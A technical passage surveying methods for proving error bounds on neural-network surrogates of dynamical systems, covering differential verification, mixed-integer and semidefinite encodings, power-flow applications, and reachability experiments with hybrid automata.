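
When both models are networks, a verifier can join them into a single network that outputs f(x) − N(x). Ordinary verification tools can process this network, but they approximate its two halves separately, and the approximation errors add up. Differential verification avoids much of this error by bounding the difference between the two original networks at every layer.

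Suppose a value is between 0 and 10, and the first network multiplies it by 1 while the second multiplies it by 0.99. The outputs range from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 9.9, so subtracting these ranges puts the difference between −9.9 and 10. But the difference is 0.01 times the value, so it is actually between 0 and 0.1.

For a whole layer, let x and y be the values entering the two networks, with weights W₁ and W₂ and constants b₁ and b₂. The difference after the layer is

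W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other terms add the new difference from this layer. Applying the ReLU then never increases the absolute difference. If both units are on, the difference stays the same, and if both are off, it becomes zero. If only one is on, the difference lies between zero and its previous value.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced this technique in *ReluDiff* (2020) and compared it with two tools for single networks, which they ran on the combined network. They improved the approximations in a successor, NeuroDiff.

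*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer tool, VeryDiff, which uses zonotopes. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of unknowns between −1 and 1. For example, an input between 0 and 1 is 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is one of these unknowns. The two networks being compared share the same input unknowns, so equal terms cancel when VeryDiff subtracts one network's values from the other's.

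A zonotope needs an extra unknown for every ReLU unit that could be on or off. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate the resulting loss of precision with a network that computes max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0) for inputs between 0 and 1. The zonotope gives an output range of 0 to 3, while the true range is 0 to 2. The extra unknowns must also correspond across the two networks and their difference. Otherwise, as Athavale and colleagues explain, the result would be no tighter than subtracting the separate enclosures.

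Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, on pairs consisting of a network and a pruned copy with some units or connections removed. VeryDiff proved error bounds in 150 cases for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN. For networks that classify handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved bounds in 352 cases and α,β-CROWN in 175, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples to false bounds, 110 compared with 62.

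The advantage depends on the two networks having similar weights, and Teuber and colleagues report that larger differences can reduce it. The method also needs networks with the same number of layers, though it can pad a narrow layer with zeros. The two Lorenz networks have the same number of layers, but the smaller one was trained from scratch, so its weights don't correspond to those of the larger one and differential verification would probably gain little. The method is better suited to a surrogate made by pruning the reference network or rounding its weights.

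Later work extends the technique in other directions. *SimCert* (2026) applies it to compressed networks, including ones with rounded weights, and adds probabilistic certificates, but these are not enough for inflation. Athavale and colleagues compare one network's outputs at two nearby inputs, and they verified the core of their soundness proof in the proof checker Isabelle.

### How the cost grows

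The number of boxes depends mainly on how sharply f curves and in how many directions. In n dimensions, if M bounds the curvature of f and a box extends h from its centre along every axis, the Taylor remainder is at most Mnh²/2 in absolute value.

Suppose M = 1, the domain runs from −1 to 1 along each axis, and the remainder must be at most 0.01. With two variables, h can be 0.1, so 10 boxes per axis are enough, or 100 in total. With seven variables, h has to be about 0.053, which takes 19 boxes per axis, or about 890 million in total. At the Lorenz run's average of 0.09 seconds per box, checking them would take more than two and a half years.

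Halving the permitted remainder or doubling the curvature multiplies the number of boxes by √2 for each curved axis, so the total doubles with two such axes and grows about elevenfold with seven. These figures assume equal boxes and curvature in every direction, so adaptive splitting can need far fewer boxes when f is nearly linear over most of the domain or along some of its axes.

Near the state with the largest error, the remainder has to fit inside the margin between ε and the worst-case error E, so reducing the margin to a quarter generally halves the width of the boxes there. A more accurate network lowers E and makes a smaller ε provable with the same margin, but it usually has more units, which makes each Marabou query slower. For the steam governor, increasing the network from 12 units to 192 reduced the certified ε from 0.105 to 0.06 but raised the time from 0.18 to 69.47 seconds.

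Proofs for large networks can take a lot of computation even when the networks have few inputs. Teuber and colleagues note that deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete. Every known algorithm for such problems takes time exponential in the size of the networks in the worst case.

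## Proof by mixed-integer optimisation

A verifier can also search for the worst-case error with a mixed-integer solver. Unlike the global optimisers used for sampling, the solver keeps a proven upper limit on that error, and this limit is a sound error bound. The user doesn't have to propose a value of ε first, which dReal and the box method require.

Each output requires solving two optimisation problems, as with dReal's queries. Maximising f(x) − N(x) gives the surrogate's largest underestimate, and maximising N(x) − f(x) gives its largest overestimate. The largest of these values across all outputs is the worst-case error.

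A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU network fits this form exactly, so most of the difficulty comes from a nonlinear f, which does not.

### Encoding a ReLU unit

Let a be the input of a unit and y = max(a, 0) its output. Suppose that a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds a binary variable z, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

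- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ a
- y ≤ uz
- y ≤ a − l(1 − z)

If z = 0, the constraints y ≤ uz and y ≥ 0 force y to be zero, and y ≥ a then requires a ≤ 0. The last constraint becomes y ≤ a − l, which has no effect because a is never below l. If z = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ a. Combined with y ≥ a, this gives y = a, and y ≥ 0 then requires a ≥ 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs of a and y that the unit can produce.

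In the x² example, the surrogate is N(x) = 0.5x + y with y = max(x − 0.5, 0). On the domain [0, 1], the unit's input runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the constraints that contain z are y ≤ 0.5z and y ≤ x − 0.5z. The whole network needs only one binary variable. A deeper network needs the same four constraints for every unit that can switch, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs.

### Big-M constants

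Optimisation researchers call l and u big-M constants, because any numbers large enough in magnitude make the encoding correct. If they are too small, the encoding is unsound, because the constraints exclude part of the domain without warning. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, for example, the x² surrogate's constraints have solutions only for x between 0.3 and 0.7. The largest error there is 0.06, so the solver would return that instead of the true worst case, 0.0625.

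Constants that are too large are sound but slow the solver down. The solver first relaxes the problem by letting z take any value between 0 and 1. With the correct constants, the relaxed constraints keep y at or below 0.5x, which is also CROWN's upper line for this unit. With −5 and 5, they allow y to reach 0.5x + 2.25. At x = 1 the relaxed network could output 3.25, although the true output is 1.

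Interval arithmetic or CROWN can supply valid constants. If either method proves that a unit's input never changes sign, the unit is linear over the whole domain and needs no binary variable. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) verifies systems with neural network controllers. For a controller with 300 ReLU units, switching to CROWN reduced the number of units with a binary variable from 126 to 53, but reduced the running time by only 13%.

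### Two ways to handle a nonlinear reference model

If f is quadratic, the verifier can keep it unchanged and solve a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP), which some commercial solvers accept. Otherwise, the verifier can replace f(x) with a new variable w and require w to lie between piecewise-linear lower and upper bounds on f(x). This keeps the problem a MILP and works for many kinds of formula, but it loosens the final error bound.

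Tangents and chords give such an enclosure for x². The tangents at 0.25 and 0.75, which also appeared in the Taylor models, give the lower limits

w ≥ 0.5x − 0.0625 and w ≥ 1.5x − 0.5625.

A convex curve is never above a chord between two of its points. The chords that join the points at 0, 0.5 and 1 give

w ≤ 0.5x for x up to 0.5, and w ≤ 1.5x − 0.5 from there on.

These chords coincide with the surrogate's two pieces, so w − N(x) is at most zero. The tangents are parallel to the pieces and 0.0625 lower, so w − N(x) is at least −0.0625. Solving the two problems gives the exact range of the difference, from −0.0625 to 0.

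A coarser enclosure gives a looser bound. With one tangent at 0.5 and one chord from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.25. In general, if the upper and lower functions are never more than η apart, w is always within η of f(x), so the computed bound exceeds the true worst-case error by at most η.

As in the Taylor method, the state the solver returns can be a false alarm. In the two-piece enclosure, w − N(x) can equal −0.0625 at every x in the domain, so the solver might return x = 0.5, where the surrogate has no error.

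Only the chords need binary variables, because w has to be above both tangents but below only the chord for the piece that contains x. In one encoding, x is a weighted average of the breakpoints 0, 0.5 and 1, and w is at most the same weighted average of their squares. Without further constraints, x = 0.5 could be half of 0 plus half of 1, which would let w reach 0.5 instead of 0.25. A binary variable for each piece prevents this by allowing weight only on the two ends of one piece. Akinwande and colleagues also tried a compact version that numbers the pieces in binary, so it needs only about log₂(m) binary variables for m pieces. It reduced the running time on their two hardest problems by 32% and 16%.

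### What an unfinished search proves

Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound, splitting the problem into cases when the relaxed version isn't precise enough. At every stage the solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case error. The lower bound is the largest error at any actual state it has tried. The upper bound, called the dual bound, is the largest value that the relaxed problems still allow in any case it hasn't ruled out.

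The x² example needs only one split. To maximise N(x) − x², the solver first relaxes z, letting it take any value between 0 and 1. y can then be as high as 0.5x, so the objective becomes x − x², which has a maximum of 0.25 at x = 0.5, where the actual error is zero. The solver then treats z = 0 and z = 1 separately, and each case has a maximum of 0.0625.

| Work completed | Largest error found | Dual bound |
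|---|---|---|
| Relaxed problem | 0 | 0.25 |
| Case z = 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Case z = 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

If the solver runs out of time after the relaxed problem, the dual bound of 0.25 is a sound error bound, though it is four times the true maximum error. The largest error found by then is zero, which is not a sound bound. After the case z = 0, the largest error found equals the true maximum, but the solver has not yet proved this because it has not ruled out a larger error in the other case.

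Maximising x² − N(x) is harder because the solver has to find the maximum of a convex curve, and relaxing z doesn't help with that. The solver bounds x² from above with a chord, as in the MILP, and splits the range of x until the chords are close enough to the curve. With one chord from 0 to 1, the dual bound is 0.25, and splitting at 0.5 reduces it to zero.

### Power flow in electricity grids

*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) applies this kind of proof to much larger problems. An electricity grid connects generators and loads at points called buses. The AC power flow equations give the power entering the grid at each bus as a quadratic function of the voltages, with each alternating voltage written as two numbers. The function is quadratic because power is voltage times current, and the currents in a grid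 are linear functions of the voltages.

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis trace the approach to 2020 research on optimal power flow, the problem of running a grid's generators as cheaply as possible within the grid's limits. The researchers trained networks to solve a version with a simplified, linear grid model, so both the network and the correct solution could be encoded in one MILP. They used it to compute how far the network's answers could exceed the grid's limits and how much more they could cost than the optimal solution.

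With the full AC equations, which are quadratic, a solver searching for a neural network's worst violation of a line limit on a 39-bus grid did not close the gap between its lower and upper bounds within five hours. The dual (upper) bound from such a run would still be sound, but it might be too large to be useful. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis set out to compute tighter upper bounds in the time available.

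Their surrogates take the voltages at every bus and predict the power entering the grid at each bus, the squared magnitude of each voltage and the squared current in each line. Each network has one hidden layer of 25 to 100 ReLU units, which corrects a linear approximation of the quadratic equations. A MILP that schedules generators can include a network of this form, but not the quadratic equations themselves. For each output, the verification problem maximises f(x) − N(x) and then N(x) − f(x).

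They computed the big-M constants in three stages. Interval arithmetic gave rough values, which they tightened first by linear optimisation with relaxed binary variables and then by solving a separate MILP for each constant. Even with a limit of 75 seconds for each constant, this took almost five hours. If a run reaches the time limit, its dual bound must be used as the constant, because the largest value found could be too small, which would make the encoding unsound.

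### Removing the whole-number variables

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis relax the MIQP into a semidefinite program, which is convex, so a solver can find its maximum without case splits. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and arranges the new variables in a matrix. The matrix must have no negative eigenvalue, but the new variables need not equal the products they replace. The binary variables can take any value from 0 to 1.

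This relaxation is almost useless by itself. In the x² example, a variable X replaces x². The eigenvalue condition requires only that X is at least x², so X can be arbitrarily large and X − N(x) has no maximum.

Multiplying constraints together gives upper limits on X. Since x and 1 − x are both at least zero, so is their product x − x². Writing X for x² gives X ≤ x, which brings the bound on f − N down to 0.25. Two more products finish the proof:

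- x ≥ 0 and y − x + 0.5 ≥ 0 give xy − x² + 0.5x ≥ 0;
- y ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0 give y − xy ≥ 0.

With X standing for x² and W for xy, adding the two inequalities cancels the W terms and leaves 0.5x + y − X ≥ 0. Since N(x) = 0.5x + y, this shows that f − N is never positive, which is the exact answer. The proof doesn't use z.

Constraints made by multiplying others in this way are called Sherali-Adams cuts. A real problem has far too many to use them all. One output of the 14-bus network has 398 linear constraints and so 158,404 products. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis start with a few cuts, solve the relaxed problem, add the cuts that its solution violates most, and solve again. In the 14-bus example, they added eight cuts in each of four rounds, and these 32 cuts caused about 2,500 others to hold.

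They prove that the bound never rises from one round to the next and is never below the true maximum. This holds because each relaxed problem allows every solution of the original, and each new cut removes only combinations that the original doesn't allow. The user can therefore stop after any round with a sound bound.

### Results on four grids

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis tested grids with 14, 57, 118 and 200 buses, letting every load vary by up to 50% in either direction. For each grid, they bounded the surrogate's error in active and reactive power at the five most connected buses. (Reactive power flows back and forth without doing any work.) They ran ten rounds of cuts, then gave the commercial solver Gurobi 9.5 the same time on the unrelaxed MIQP and took its dual bound. Each ratio is Gurobi's bound divided by theirs.

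| Buses | Inputs | ReLU units | Active power: mean ratio (range) | Reactive power: mean ratio (range) | Mean times (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27 | 25 | 37.8 (8.6–89.2) | 21.2 (2.8–47.3) | 16 and 17 |
| 57 | 113 | 50 | 46.3 (3.2–107.3) | 20.8 (2.7–67.4) | 128 and 132 |
| 118 | 235 | 75 | 7.7 (1.5–18.3) | 2.5 (1.1–4.6) | 319 and 348 |
| 200 | 399 | 100 | 3,041 (30.7–5,007.5) | 741.5 (9.1–1,280.1) | 2,007 and 1,397 |

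The cuts gave the tighter bound in every trial, but the ratios compare two upper bounds, so they don't measure how close either is to the worst-case error. A ratio of 3,041 may mostly reflect how little progress Gurobi had made on the largest grid in about half an hour.

For a different output, the squared voltage at one bus of the 57-bus grid, Gurobi found the exact maximum of N − f, which gives a direct check of how tight the cuts are. The cuts came within 5% of this maximum but took almost a hundred times as long. Gurobi is fast here because subtracting a squared voltage leaves a concave quadratic term, as in maximising N(x) − x², so only the ReLU units need splitting.

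The proof that each round gives an upper bound assumes that the solver finds the exact maximum of each relaxed problem. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis used the solver MOSEK, which works with rounded numbers. They had to loosen its numerical tolerances to 10⁻⁶ to stop it from stalling, so a reported bound could be slightly too small. They call numerical sensitivity the method's greatest challenge. To reduce it, they set every network weight smaller than 0.001 to zero after training, so the bounds apply to the trimmed network, not the original. They also expect problems much larger than the 200-bus grid to be out of reach without a different relaxation.

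### From power flow to dynamics

The power flow equations relate quantities at the same moment and don't predict a next state, so these experiments involve no trajectories and no inflation. But the method depends only on f being quadratic, so it would work equally well if f returned a next state or a rate of change. The Lorenz equations, for example, contain only linear terms and products of two state variables. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis note that any polynomial can be put into quadratic form by adding variables. The x³ in the jet-engine model, for instance, becomes sx with the new variable s = x².

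Their setup maximises the error only over voltages for which the surrogate predicts that the grid is within its limits. That suits a planner who uses the surrogate to choose among such states. A verifier would have to remove this restriction, because inflation needs the bound to hold at every state the reference model visits, including those where the surrogate's prediction is outside the limits.

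Later research on power grids covers larger systems but bounds constraint violations rather than model error. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) train networks to choose operating points for grids of 57 to 793 buses. They use linear bound propagation during training to reduce the worst violation of limits on voltages, currents and generators, and then verify the trained networks. A network that keeps every voltage within its limits can still be far from the solution it is meant to imitate.

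Giraud and colleagues use two network designs. The first predicts only the generator settings, and an iterative solver then works out the rest of the grid's state. Bound propagation can't pass through that solver. The second predicts every voltage directly, so explicit formulas give the remaining quantities. A reference model that runs an iterative solver at each step would also block bound propagation.

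### Piecewise-linear enclosures of dynamics

Many dynamics models contain sines, exponentials or divisions, which a quadratic solver can't handle directly. Akinwande and colleagues bound these terms above and below with piecewise-linear functions, generalising the tangents and chords from the x² example. For a function of one variable, they split the range wherever the curve changes between convex and concave. On a convex part, chords give the upper bound and tangents the lower one, and on a concave part the reverse holds. They choose the breakpoints to minimise the area between the curve and the lines.

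Functions of several variables are built from one-variable functions by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. In a simple model of a car, the forward motion is v cos θ, where v is the speed and θ the heading. Once lines enclose cos θ, its product with v still needs a bound. The McCormick envelope bounds this product with four linear inequalities, obtained in the same way as the Sherali-Adams cuts. In a test with the car model, using the envelope instead of interval arithmetic made the reachable set after five steps 56% smaller in volume and increased the running time from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds.

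Breaking f into one-variable functions can greatly reduce the number of pieces. If each of seven variables appears in its own nonlinear function and each function needs ten pieces, the enclosure has 70 pieces, whereas a grid with ten divisions per axis has ten million boxes. The solver may still need to examine many combinations of pieces, but its dual bound often rules out large groups of them at once.

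The decomposition can also lose information. Glunt, Siefert and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks*, give the example of sin(x) + sin(x)². If a program creates a separate variable for each appearance of sin(x), those variables can take different values for the same x, which is the dependency problem again. Glunt and colleagues' program detects such repeats and uses a single variable. It represents the enclosure as a hybrid zonotope, a zonotope in which some of the unknowns must be exactly −1 or 1. These unknowns serve as the binary variables.

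Akinwande and colleagues compared their method with an older one, OVERTVerify, which keeps each multiplication or division as a separate constraint in the MILP. Their method merges the pieces into one enclosure over a grid, which is faster to solve but looser. For the car model, it took 3,941 seconds, compared with 16,348 for OVERTVerify, but produced a final reachable set about 60% larger in volume. The grid also requires much more computation as variables are added, because each cell needs its own pieces.

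These experiments show that a solver can handle a ReLU network with hundreds of units together with an enclosure of a nonlinear f. They do not bound a surrogate's error, because the network is the controller and the reachable set is that of the original dynamics. To bound that error, one would encode the surrogate in place of the controller and maximise w − N(x) and N(x) − w. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses these enclosures to compute reachable sets.

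### Approximating a network with a polynomial

The same calculation works when the network is the known function and a simpler function replaces it. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) study differential equations with a neural network as the controller. They use Flow*, which encloses the solutions of differential equations with Taylor models, and Sherlock, which computes the range of a ReLU network's output with MILPs.

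Running the two tools in turn works badly because Sherlock passes on only the range of the controller's output, so Flow* has to allow any output in that range at any state. On a benchmark with four state variables, in which a motor turns a mass, the computed set grew so large that the analysis could not continue after two control steps.

Dutta and colleagues instead fit a polynomial p to samples of the network N over the current set of states. The polynomial and a proven bound on p(x) − N(x) together form a Taylor model, which Flow* can use and which keeps the connection between state and output.

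Maximising the difference between p and the network N directly would be too hard for existing solvers, even with tiny networks. Dutta and colleagues therefore replace p with a piecewise-linear function q that is provably within a chosen tolerance of it. A MILP then bounds the difference between q and N, and adding the two bounds gives a sound bound on the difference between p and N. In the x² example, take p(x) = x² as the approximation of N. If q consists of the chords of p between 0, 0.5 and 1, it differs from p by at most 1/16 and equals N, so the total is again 1/16.

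Sherlock speeds up the MILP with a local search, which uses gradient steps to find states with a larger difference. When the local search stops improving, the MILP solver searches for a state whose difference exceeds the largest found so far by at least a small fixed amount. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the largest difference found plus that amount is a sound bound. The bound depends only on this final proof, so the local search can use any method to find large differences.

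Dutta and colleagues could continue the four-variable benchmark beyond 20 control steps by using the polynomial instead of the output range. They tested eleven controllers with 50 to 500 units on systems with 2 to 17 state variables, and report that the method was faster and more accurate than combining the two tools directly.

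## Experiments on reachability with certified surrogates

Inflating a surrogate by a proven error bound is sound, but it is useful for verification only if the inflated surrogate is easier to analyse than the reference model. Researchers have tested this on a few models. A fair test must count the time spent training and certifying the surrogate as well as computing reachable sets.

### From a ReLU network to a hybrid automaton

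For a differential equation, the inflated surrogate is dx/dt = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε. In 2022 the tools for analysing neural differential equations could not include the disturbance d, so Abate and colleagues translated the surrogate into a hybrid automaton, a model with finitely many modes and transitions between them. Each mode has its own differential equation and its own region of states.

Each mode corresponds to one activation pattern, a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. With one hidden layer, the network computes W₂ max(W₁x + b₁, 0) + b₂. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The mode's equation is then

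dx/dt = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ + d.

This equation is affine (linear plus a constant), with the disturbance added. The mode's region contains the states where every "on" unit has an input of at least zero and every "off" unit an input of at most zero. Each condition is a linear inequality. Deeper networks work the same way, with one diagonal matrix per hidden layer.

The two-piece surrogate for x² gives a small example if we read its output as a rate of change, so that it approximates dx/dt = x². It has two modes, both with |d| ≤ 0.0625:

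- for x from 0 to 0.5, dx/dt = 0.5x + d;
- for x from 0.5 to 1, dx/dt = 1.5x − 0.5 + d.

At 0.5 both formulas give a rate of 0.25. The disturbance is too small to reverse this rate, so the state can cross only from the first mode to the second. Abate and colleagues don't check the direction of crossing and allow a transition between any two regions that share a corner. The unnecessary transitions add computing time but can't remove a trajectory.

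Suppose x starts between 0.3 and 0.4. After one time unit, the automaton allows x to be anywhere from 0.414 to 0.845, which contains the reference model's range of 0.429 to 0.667. By then, part of the automaton's set has crossed into the second mode and part is still in the first, so a tool has to follow both parts. With many modes, the set can split repeatedly.

Most activation patterns never occur in the domain, so Abate and colleagues use a tree search to find the ones that do. For each unit, the search uses linear optimisation to check whether the unit can be on in one part of the current region and off in another. If it can, the search branches. Otherwise, it fixes the unit's state and moves on.

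### The comparison with Flow*

Abate and colleagues analysed their automata with SpaceEx, which encloses all the states that a hybrid system with affine equations can reach up to a chosen time. They compared this with running Flow*, the Taylor-model tool, directly on the reference equations. For each of six models, they chose a set of starting states, a set of dangerous states and a time limit.

| Model | Time limit | Flow* (s) | Surrogate, total (s) | SpaceEx alone (s) | Modes |
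|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.5 | 1.3 | 215 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Steam governor | 2.0 | 62 | 219 | 0.5 | 29 |
| Exponential | 1.0 | Failed after 1,034 | 308 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Water tank | 2.0 | No result | 49 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 1.4 | No result | 19 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 1.5 | No result | 59 | 5.1 | 32 |

The surrogate method proved all six models safe. Flow* proved only the first two safe, but was faster on both. On the exponential model, Flow*'s error bounds blew up before the time limit, even with polynomials of degree 30. It can't handle the last three models because it uses the equations' derivatives, which are unbounded where a root reaches zero. Another tool, Ariadne, doesn't formally need a Lipschitz constant, but it also failed on roots at zero because of numerical instability.

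Training and certification take up almost all of the surrogate approach's time. Once the steam governor's surrogate exists, SpaceEx needs 0.5 seconds, compared with 62 seconds for Flow*. If later safety questions about the same domain took similar times, the surrogate approach would take less total time from the fourth question on. The jet engine's surrogate would never save time, because the SpaceEx step alone takes longer than Flow*.

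Faster certification also reduces the total times. Mathiesen and colleagues certified a steam-governor network of the same size in 0.18 seconds, where dReal took 39 seconds on the same computer. With the original training and SpaceEx times added, the total is about 43 seconds, compared with 62 for Flow*. This is a rough estimate, since the experiments used different computers and separately trained networks. For the jet engine, training alone took 19 seconds, so Flow* would still be much faster.

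The experiments covered only six models with one to three variables, so they can't show how the methods compare on larger systems. The study also tested only one pair of tools, with one reported Flow* setting per model. A different setting might have avoided the blow-up on the exponential model.

The choice of dangerous states also matters. In the jet-engine problem, the dangerous states form a box with x between 0.3 and 0.35 and y between 0.5 and 0.6. When a trajectory from the middle of the starting set passes through that range of x, its y is between about 0.14 and 0.22. Even a loose reachable set could therefore avoid the box, and a closer box might have led to different verdicts for the two methods. SpaceEx and Flow* represent their sets differently, so Abate and colleagues compare only verdicts and times. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method gives tighter sets.

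### Constant, linear and smooth surrogates

A surrogate doesn't have to be linear in each region. In their 2023 study, Edwards and colleagues compared ReLU surrogates with a simpler type and a smoother one:

- A piecewise-constant surrogate has a fixed rate of change in each region. Its last hidden layer uses step units, which output 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. The tool PHAVer specialises in automata of this kind.
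- A piecewise-linear surrogate uses ReLU units, and SpaceEx analyses it as before.
- A smooth surrogate uses sigmoid units and has no separate regions. Flow* can analyse it even when the reference model has no Lipschitz constant, because the surrogate's own slopes are finite.

Gradient descent can't train step units because their slope is zero almost everywhere. Edwards and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation instead, which moves a group of candidate networks towards the best ones found so far.

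They computed reachable sets for one second of motion but did not check them against dangerous states. For each experiment, they ran four attempts in parallel and kept the first to succeed. The table gives means over ten repetitions, excluding runs that timed out. In the table, ε is the sum of the error bounds on the separate outputs.

| Model | Surrogate | ε | Modes | Reachable sets (s) | Total (s) |
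|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | Constant | 0.22 | 5.3 | 0.01 | 7.3 |
| | Linear | 0.09 | 7.0 | 0.08 | 70 |
| | Smooth | 0.07 | 1 | 4.4 | 18 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | Constant | 1.21 | 26.5 | 0.74 | 16 |
| | Linear | 0.12 | 14.0 | 0.99 | 52 |
| | Smooth | 0.08 | 1 | 69 | 97 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | Constant | 1.97 | 73.4 | 16 | 33 |
| | Linear | 0.12 | 23.8 | 4.4 | 86 |
| | Smooth | 0.08 | 1 | 266 | 368 |
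| Water tank, 4 variables | Constant | 2.57 | 1.5 | 16 | 232 |
| | Linear | 0.80 | 8.1 | 0.13 | 21 |
| | Smooth | 0.35 | 1 | 30 | 133 |
| Water tank, 6 variables | Linear | 1.30 | 16.0 | 0.26 | 426 |
| Neural network | Constant | 1.83 | 63.1 | 1.6 | 70 |
| | Linear | 0.20 | 5.8 | 0.04 | 18 |
| | Smooth | 0.20 | 1 | 77 | 127 |

Smooth surrogates had the smallest or joint-smallest errors, but their reachable sets took at least 50 times as long to compute as those of the piecewise-linear surrogates. Piecewise-constant surrogates had the lowest total times on the first three models but much larger errors. On the second non-Lipschitz model, their mean ε was about 16 times that of the piecewise-linear surrogates.

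The four-variable tank's piecewise-constant surrogate was simple but hard to analyse. It had only one or two modes on average, yet computing its reachable sets took an average of 16 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for the piecewise-linear version. Edwards and colleagues attribute such slowdowns to the larger ε. The two versions were also analysed with different tools, and the piecewise-constant times ranged from 0.2 to 92 seconds, so their average depends heavily on a few slow runs.

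Poor training explains much of that large ε. Each of the tank's four rates varies over a range of width 1, so using the midpoint of each range as a constant prediction over the whole domain would give an error of at most 0.5 per rate, or 2.0 in total. The trained networks averaged 2.57, which is worse than these constants.

The last reference model in the table is itself a neural network, with three hidden layers of smooth units, trained on data from a two-variable system. Flow* took 205 seconds to analyse it directly, while the piecewise-linear surrogate took 18 seconds, including training and certification. This reference model is the only one in the two studies for which both methods worked and the surrogate was faster overall. The guarantee covers the reference network, but not the system that produced its training data.

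Reachable sets that are quick to compute can still be too wide to be useful. The six-variable tank's sets took only 0.26 seconds, but the computation had to allow for an error of about 0.22 in each variable's rate of change. For a variable that follows dx/dt = −x, a disturbance of that size would by itself create a range about 0.27 wide after one second. Without the disturbance, the starting range of 0.01 would shrink to 0.004. Edwards and colleagues tightened the error bound ε separately in each region before computing the sets, so the actual ranges may have been narrower.

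### Certified reachable sets without an error bound

Some papers use "certified" for a guarantee about the network alone. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, Shen and Chou (2026) compute reachable sets quickly enough for a robot to use them while planning. Their tool, DiffReach, runs on a graphics processor and uses Taylor models for equations and CROWN for networks.

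Shen and Chou trained one planning network on data from a simulator of a robot pushing a T-shaped object, and another on data from the flight equations of a quadrotor. DiffReach computes sets that contain every state the trained network can predict from an uncertain starting state. Shen and Chou note that the guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics". They prove no bound on the network's error relative to the simulator or equations, so the sets may miss states that these reference models can reach.

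They suggest adding an error bound from conformal prediction, which estimates a likely range of errors from held-out data. Its guarantee is probabilistic, so inflation would still be unsound. Proving an error bound would also be difficult for both planning networks. In the pushing task, the simulator's behaviour changes abruptly when objects touch. The quadrotor network takes only the aircraft's position and the commanded velocity as inputs, while the equations also depend on its actual velocity and tilt. An error bound would have to hold for every velocity and tilt that can occur, so it could be large.

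Shen and Chou ran 64 sampled states from each starting set through the true dynamics to measure how loose the certified sets were. They compared the volume of each certified set with that of a box around the resulting states. A certified set can have a larger volume than the box without containing it, and 64 samples can't prove that the certified set contains every reachable state.

DiffReach can also analyse known equations directly, which leaves no surrogate error to bound. The largest test was a swarm of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables. It appears to use the flight equations, since it has twelve variables per aircraft and the planning network has only three. DiffReach computed 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds, and a surrogate can save little time when direct analysis is this fast. The position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs.

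The training method could still help with certified surrogates. Shen and Chou penalise the total width of the reachable sets during training, which favours networks that don't spread uncertainty. The resulting networks were almost as accurate as those from ordinary training, and their reachable sets were much smaller. A verifier could train a surrogate this way and then prove an error bound for it by one of the usual methods.

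### Network size and usable reachable sets

How small ε needs to be depends on the safety question. In Abate and colleagues' water-tank problem, the level starts at 0.01 or less, and the dangerous levels begin at 2. The reference model reaches about 1.30 at the time limit. The surrogate's rate can be too high by ε, and the disturbance can add another ε, so the inflated model can rise no faster than

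dx/dt = 1.5 − √x + 2ε.

| ε | Highest possible level at time 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 1.82 |
| 0.27 | 2.01 |

Any ε up to 0.26 is therefore enough to prove safety if the tool computes the sets precisely. The piecewise-linear surrogates in the 2023 study had an ε of at most 0.10, so they would pass easily. The loosest piecewise-constant surrogate had an ε of 0.27 and might fail.

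The usual way to reduce ε is to train a larger network, which adds modes. In Abate and colleagues' runs with ten random seeds, increasing the network from 10 units to 30 roughly halved the jet engine's mean ε but raised the mean number of regions from 9 to 61. For the steam governor, increasing it from 10 units to 20 cut ε by only a third but raised the number of regions from 27 to 236. SpaceEx performs poorly with large numbers of modes, which Abate and colleagues list as the second obstacle to scaling, after the computation needed for certification.

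Verification researchers face the same choice with other simplified models. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), current algorithms either take a long time to produce small abstractions or quickly produce large ones that take a lot of computation to analyse. *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (2024) also notes that reachability is easier to compute for networks with fewer layers and units.

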